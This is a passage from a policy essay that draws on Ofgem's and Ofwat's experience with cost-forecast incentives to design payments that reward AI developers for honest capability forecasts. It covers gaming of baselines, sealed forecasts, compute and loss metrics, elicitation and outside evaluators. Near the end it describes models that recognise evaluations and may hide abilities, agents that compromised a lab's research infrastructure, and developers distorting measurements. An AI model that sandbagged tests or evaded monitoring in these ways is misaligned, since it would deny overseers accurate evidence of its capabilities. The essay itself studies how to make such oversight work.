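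The last step assumes that companies responded only to the menu, which Frontier doubted. The other points are stronger, and some also apply to the 2018 figures. CEPA found that network companies had generally improved their service while spending less, which suggests real gains in efficiency. It also found that companies had benefited a good deal from luck. Favourable input prices added 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points to several networks' returns on equity. Scottish transmission companies had received money to connect power stations that developers then delayed or cancelled. Gas companies had allowances for an expensive way of replacing old iron pipes after the safety regulator had given them more freedom over how to do it.

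Ofgem's own estimates were also too high. In the March slides, the companies' forecasts were about 10% above Ofgem's figures and 18% above expected spending, which implies that Ofgem overestimated spending by about 7%. This pattern would arise if something unforeseen had reduced spending, or if Ofgem had let the companies' forecasts influence its own.

Savings don't fully excuse the high forecasts, because a company that expects to find savings should include them in its forecast, and the menu pays it to do so. The July decision on Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) said that companies had forecast too high over successive price controls. Good luck could explain this happening once, but companies that are repeatedly surprised in the same direction should adjust their forecasts. They therefore seem to have inflated them somewhat, though the figures can't show by how much. An AI regulator would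 face the same ambiguity if developers kept reaching thresholds earlier than they had forecast.

### When the forecast moves the baseline

The menu makes honesty the company's best choice only if the company can't influence the baseline. Ofgem came to doubt this assumption most. It built some of its estimates from the companies' own plans, especially in transmission, where it had few similar companies to compare. Even though he was defending the scheme, Shuttleworth had already agreed in 2008 that the estimates by Ofgem's consultants were not independent.

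If a company's forecast has even a slight influence on Ofgem's baseline, the table no longer makes honesty the most profitable choice. Each extra £1 million in the baseline is worth about £0.5 million to the company, which keeps half the gap between the baseline and its spending. Suppose a company will spend 100, and Ofgem's baseline rises by a tenth of any exaggeration. The company would then do best to forecast about 122, because the misstatement costs it 0.59 but the higher baseline is worth 1.16. Under the stronger table, the most profitable exaggeration would fall from about 22 points to about 5.

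The timing of the plans may have made it easier for companies to exaggerate their costs. Companies that missed the fast track submitted two plans, and only the second counted towards the payment. Slides for a May workshop on Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) acknowledged that this might have weakened the incentive to submit a good first forecast. A company could have exaggerated its costs in the first plan to influence Ofgem's view of them, without reducing its payment.

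A consultation on Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gave other reasons for ending the scheme. One was that companies that disliked losses might forecast high, because a higher forecast reduced their share of any overspend. Shuttleworth's calculations suggest that ordinary risk aversion would have had little effect. When a company's spending could vary by 5% either way, risk aversion raised the best forecast for it to submit by one percentage point, and even a variation of 40 points raised it by only two or three.

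Ofgem also thought the scheme was too complicated to explain inside a company, and it had seen no evidence that companies paid their own staff for accurate forecasts. AI developers could easily have the same problem. If the legal department files the forecast and researchers earn nothing for helping to make it accurate, a payment to the company may never influence the people who know most about the next model.

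Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the incentive when Ofgem consulted them in 2018. They blamed special circumstances for the gaps and proposed simpler categories, stronger rewards and earlier publication of the table. Other respondents thought the rewards had been too generous. Ofgem concluded in its final decision, *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), that publishing the table earlier would not have solved the baseline problem.

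### What companies reveal, regulators use again

Ofgem and the companies also bargain repeatedly. Ofgem uses what a company spends in one price control to set its allowance in the next, so a company that shows how cheaply it can work may get less money later. CEPA calls this a repeated game and says it benefits customers, who eventually pay lower charges. But the company may gain by revealing its savings slowly.

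In CEPA's example, a company with an allowance of £10 million a year discovers how to do the work for £8 million. It keeps 60% of savings up to a tenth of its allowance and 20% of anything beyond that. If it cuts its spending to £8 million at once, its total profit over 45 years is worth £4.8 million in today's money. If it cuts to £9 million first and waits until later price controls to cut further, its profit is worth £6.9 million. The delay raises what customers pay from £202.9 million to £211.6 million.

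Forecasts of AI capabilities could lead to the same kind of delay. If a regulator used this year's forecast to decide next year's safeguards, developers would have a reason to disclose fast progress gradually. A payment settled at the end of each round wouldn't remove that reason unless it also covered what the developer stood to lose in later rounds. A promise not to reuse the forecasts would remove it, but the regulator would then have to ignore information it needs for safety.

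### Ofwat paid for low forecasts instead

Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, also tried a menu in its 2014 price review, with companies choosing their share of savings after Ofwat had set their allowances. Bristol Water appealed, and the Competition and Markets Authority rejected the menu for that company. CEPA reports that the authority did not think the menu would do much to make companies forecast more accurately. Some of the criticism was specific to Ofwat's version, since under Ofgem's scheme the forecast itself determined the company's share.

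For its 2019 review, Ofwat replaced the menu with a table that gave better terms to companies with lower forecasts. If Ofwat estimated a company's costs at 100 and the company spent 110, it lost 6.0 if it had forecast 110 but only 5.0 if it had forecast 100 or less. If it spent 90, it earned 6.0 if it had forecast 90 and 6.5 if it had forecast 80. The lowest forecast in the table was at least as good for a company as an honest one, whatever it expected to spend.

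CEPA warned that companies might therefore submit unrealistically low figures. Ofwat expected that the need for board approval and companies' dislike of being seen to overspend would limit this. An AI regulator worried that developers would understate capabilities could make the opposite mistake by paying more for alarming forecasts, whether or not developers believed them.

### What Ofgem uses now

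Ofgem's replacement no longer uses a company's forecast to select its contract from a menu. Under the 2019 decision, Ofgem sets a high incentive rate only for costs that Ofgem can estimate confidently without relying on the company's forecast. The rate is 50% for those costs and 15% for the others, and the company keeps the average of the two, weighted by cost, on any saving. If half its costs are in each group, it keeps 32.5%. For local electricity networks, rates of 15% to 50% replaced the 53% to 58% received by companies that were not fast-tracked, according to the consultancy Oxera (2021).

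A separate Business Plan Incentive rewards or penalises a company for the plan itself. Under Ofgem's 2019 design, a company lost 0.5% of its allowance if its plan was incomplete, and 10% of any poorly justified costs that Ofgem removed from the less certain part of the plan. It could earn a reward by forecasting costs below an independent benchmark or by offering customers something of extra value. Much of the incentive rewards evidence that Ofgem can examine before anyone knows the outcome.

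Ofgem has kept a version of the Business Plan Incentive for the current price control, which runs from April 2026 to March 2031. GEMA, Ofgem's governing authority, explains this in its response to the companies that have appealed against the control. Oxera (2025) reports that six of the eight companies earned a reward, and that results ranged from a loss to a gain of 0.118 percentage points in the return on equity. Ofgem allowed 85% of the spending companies requested, up from 84% in the previous control. The new incentive has not visibly narrowed the gap between requested and allowed spending, although that gap also depends on how strict Ofgem is.

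### An AI regulator would start with less

Ofgem could insist that companies' reported past spending match their audited accounts, an advantage no AI regulator has. A company therefore had little chance to invent the outcome that determined its payment, though Ofgem thought auditors would be much less useful for judging forecasts. Even with accounts, the outcome could be ambiguous, because a company might underspend by postponing expensive work until the next price control. An AI developer could similarly postpone a revealing test, and the regulator would have no comparable accounts to check for the delay.

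Networks are also unusual in doing much the same work in the same places for decades, so their past spending is a reasonable guide to their future spending. Ofgem can often compare one company with another, too. Even so, its baseline wasn't independent enough of the companies. For an unreleased AI model, a regulator might have to get almost the whole baseline from the developer. In the table above, letting just a tenth of an exaggeration into the baseline was enough to make a forecast of 122 pay better than the truth.

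A network company also expects to still be operating at the next price control, and it has a licence to protect and customers who can't leave. An AI developer could run out of money, merge with a rival or stop training frontier models before a forecast comes due. Even with companies it could rely on to stay and settle their accounts, Ofgem still couldn't tell after fourteen years how much of the gap came from inflated forecasts.

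## What AI developers have forecast, and whether the outcome can be measured

AI developers have published many dates for future capabilities but very few probabilities, and they have mostly decided for themselves whether a capability arrived on time. This makes their forecasts harder to check than the ones Ofgem dealt with, which were in pounds and could be compared with a set of accounts.

### Dates without probabilities

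OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the best-known public statements. None of the five below came with a probability.

| Statement | Made in | Kind | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Goal | Declared met | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 | Goal | Not yet due | None named |
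| OpenAI: AI capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | November 2025 | Forecast | Exceeded | Proof-checking software |
| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Forecast | Still open | None named |
| Anthropic's CEO: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Forecast | Disputed | Anthropic's CEO |

OpenAI's dates for building an AI intern and an AI researcher are goals. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that Altman, the company's CEO, announced them on a livestream. Altman also said then that OpenAI might totally fail to reach them. The announcement would have been honest even if he privately gave the intern a 30% chance of arriving on time. A regulator couldn't score it as a forecast, because a goal isn't a statement of what the company believes will happen.

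Forecasts in words are only a little better. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Someone who gave 2026 a 5% chance could sincerely have written that. Five months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and able to work alone for days or weeks. That is a much stronger claim, but readers can't tell whether "expected" meant 55% or 95%.

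Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered. In October 2025 he said AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. Anyone who took the forecast to cover the whole software industry could fairly call it wrong.

OpenAI erred in the other direction, by forecasting too little. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It stated the later forecast confidently but imprecisely. In October 2026, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A company trying to impress investors would probably not have forecast so little, though one trying to seem measured to policymakers might have.

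The European duty should produce better material, since it calls for a range of dates or a probability distribution. But signatories give their forecasts to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where that helps to manage serious risks. Published estimates are hard to find, although a template safety framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

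### How OpenAI decided that it had an intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

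An AI classifier judged whether OpenAI's agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and the company excluded cases where the result was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A supervised intern can be useful with that much help, but a contract for "automated research" might well require the system to work with less.

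OpenAI gave newer figures in November, in a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, pointed out that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code to serve models to users.

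If a payment had depended on agents doing half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone, OpenAI would have narrowly fallen short in October. But the company could change the success rate without changing the model. If researchers gave the agents only those two kinds of work, in equal numbers, the agents would succeed 52% of the time, but that would fall to 41% if 70% of the tasks were serving code. Researchers also tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, so a more capable model could have a lower success rate. A regulator would therefore need to fix the set of tasks in advance.

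The company also controls some of the timing. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused a major kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. Astra's share of the computing in one group of training jobs then fell sharply, and other models took up about 85% of what it lost. A forecast for "the next model" could therefore turn out wrong because of a sensible safety decision, even as another of the company's models came closer to the threshold, so the forecast event would have to cover any model the developer has.

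### What outsiders expected

Outside forecasts differ from the developers' forecasts and from one another. Most of the experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected much slower progress than lab leaders did. Unless both groups answer the same question, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from disagreement and how much from the wording of the questions.

Insiders' knowledge has mattered in at least one recent case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during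 the year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then returned to its usual pace. Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. An outsider could reasonably have suspected the company of exaggerating its progress, but would probably have been wrong. METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied, so its result isn't wholly independent of the company.

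Some outsiders' forecasts of AI progress were too cautious, by varying amounts, but others' were not. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

One outsider has published the kind of forecast that a regulator would want from developers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March she had concluded, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that this was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from 5, with ten months left. Her forecast was too low even though she had no reason to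 understate capabilities to avoid safeguards or to overstate them to sell shares.

### Telling an error from a lie

This record doesn't show whether any developer was honest, because it doesn't include what the company privately believed. OpenAI may have forecast small discoveries because it expected them, and Anthropic may sincerely expect powerful AI by early 2027.

Motive is also a poor guide to whether a forecast is honest, because the same statement can serve opposite purposes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI described its faster research on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules. An outsider who wanted a selfish reason for a high or low forecast could always find one.

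Internal forecasts would be much better evidence. They evidently exist, since Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of a future model's metrics. A developer could give a third party a sealed copy of its internal forecasts on the day it files its official one. If the official forecast gives a 0.1 chance of crossing a tier and the sealed one gives 0.4, the company has misreported, whether or not its model crosses. If both give 0.1 and the model crosses, the company was unlucky or mistaken. This comparison can work after a single round, whereas Satchidanandan and Dahleh's frequency test would need more than twenty years to detect the same lie.

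A company that expects someone to open the file can write 0.1 in both places. It would find it harder to fake the numbers it needs for its own decisions. It may have to order chips, set a launch date and schedule security work around the capabilities it expects, and basing those plans on a false forecast would be expensive. Auditors could ask for the assumptions behind the plans instead of a document written for auditors.

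Individual staff could also submit sealed forecasts. If 200 researchers put the chance at around 0.4, a company that reported 0.1 would have to explain the difference. But if their forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, management could claim that it had trusted the sceptics, so the company would have to say beforehand how it combines the forecasts into one number. Staff would need protection too, since a researcher whose forecast embarrassed the company might face retaliation.

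A company can seal a document without immediately handing over its secrets by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the company later reveals the document, everyone can check that it is the original. But a company could publish hashes of two documents, one with a forecast of 0.1 and one with 0.4, and later reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, a third party would have to register exactly one file for each forecast.

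### Measuring the model by its ingredients

Even a regulator with an honest forecast would have to base payments on what the model could actually do. Developers' most precise figures are measurements of training. In November, Pachocki published how OpenAI's pretraining loss had changed over several years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with the same kind of record for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer.

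Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often state it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

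But loss doesn't measure the gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A payment based on loss would have been about the same for both. It would also give a developer a reason to put more effort into the second stage, where gains wouldn't affect the payment. And a regulator can't tell from a loss figure whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is what the tiers concern.

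A developer could also make its loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. That trick would be obvious, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be ambiguous, such as when a company changes how it divides text into pieces for reasons of its own. But they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies.

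Outside estimates of the amount of computing used in training have a poor record, although this quantity looks easier to estimate because outsiders can count chips and data centres. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Willison (2025) records a similar correction from the year before, when Anthropic told an outside writer that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not in the 10²⁶ class. Outside estimates for one xAI training run differed by a factor of about ten, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

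Bergemann and colleagues' scheme can tolerate an outside estimate that is noisy but right on average, and these estimates apparently weren't. A regulator that knew they ran three times too high could divide by three, but it would have to learn that from the companies. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, so a company has some interest in whether its model falls above or below that threshold. Nothing suggests that Kaplan's figure is wrong, but outsiders can't check it.

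Even an accurate count of computing would be a poor guide to capability, because better methods let a developer get more from the same amount. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's total includes the second stage of training, and considers the total bad news for proposals to police AI by monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more.

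### Measuring what the model can do

Direct tests come closer to what a regulator wants to know, but their results can be very imprecise near the frontier. The 12-hour result that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains the full range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of her forecast. A regulator that had promised to pay based on whether a model passed 24 hours could not have confidently determined whether this one did. The test contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person.

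METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design AI evaluations. METR's employees judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research than coding problems that a computer can check, but the result depends on a few specialists' opinions, and a company facing a large bill would surely dispute it.

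Combining many tests helps with measurement. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into one index, and it estimated Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is narrow enough to separate most generations of models, but too wide to settle a bet on whether the model had reached 155.

The score also depends on elicitation, the testers' work on prompts, software tools and extra attempts that can raise it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that scores on a benchmark of real software repairs would be 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation at the start of 2026. If a tier began at 70%, the forecast would be "crossed" only with high elicitation, so a forecast is well defined only if it specifies the level of elicitation. A developer would prefer low elicitation if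 it wanted to avoid a charge, but high elicitation if it wanted to impress customers.

A regulator can correct for a test's false alarms as well as for the crossings it misses, if it knows both rates. In the running example, suppose the test detects 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. The regulator could charge the developer 64.3 after a positive result and pay it 7.1 after a negative one. A developer that crosses then expects to pay

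0.8 × 64.3 − 0.2 × 7.1 = 50,

and one that doesn't cross expects to pay

0.1 × 64.3 − 0.9 × 7.1 = 0.

Both are right on average, though any single bill may be wrong, so a developer that cares only about expected money has no reason to distort its forecast.

Models that recognise tests would make this correction inaccurate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves differently under test might hide an ability without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose this lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60% and the regulator doesn't notice. The expected charge for a crossing falls from 50 to about 35.7, and the developer prefers light safeguards until its chance of crossing reaches 0.28 instead of 0.2.

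The regulator could estimate the detection rate by testing models it already knows are dangerous, or by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the test finds it. But a rate measured on last year's models may not hold for the newest model, which determines the payment.

### Who could do the measuring

Developers have the best access to their models and the most to gain from the result. Even if they act in good faith, they may not measure their own progress well. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI-assisted research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

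An outside evaluator needs to see a company's unreleased models, and METR has shown that this is possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic went further in the autumn, providing internal data on training, computing and test scores, and interviews with staff. It also plans, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

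The autumn investigation also showed the limits of such access. As METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it, so even full access didn't produce a number that everyone would accept.

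Redaction is a particular problem for a Groves payment because each developer's payment depends on what happened to the others. A measurement at Anthropic could change what OpenAI owes, so OpenAI would want to see the evidence, and Anthropic would have a good commercial reason to refuse. The regulator could let an appeals body inspect the evidence in confidence, but OpenAI would then have to trust that body's judgement about a rival's model.

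An evaluator also has to be able to report results that the companies dislike. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the developers that have given it access and tokens, the units of AI use that companies normally charge for. If a company could withdraw both after an unwelcome result, the evaluator would have a reason to be lenient. That matters more for a test that triggers a payment of millions than for voluntary research.

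The AI Office could remove that pressure because it has legal power to demand documents and run evaluations. It has lacked technical staff, but METR already gives it technical assistance. It would probably work best for the office to pay two or more outside teams, guarantee their access by law, and have them test every developer's strongest internal model with the same tasks and the same budget. If the teams reported separately, the office could see how much the result depended on who did the testing. The office would have to publish the rules before developers made their forecasts. It would also have to keep the test questions secret until after settlement, or developers could train their models to do well or badly on them.
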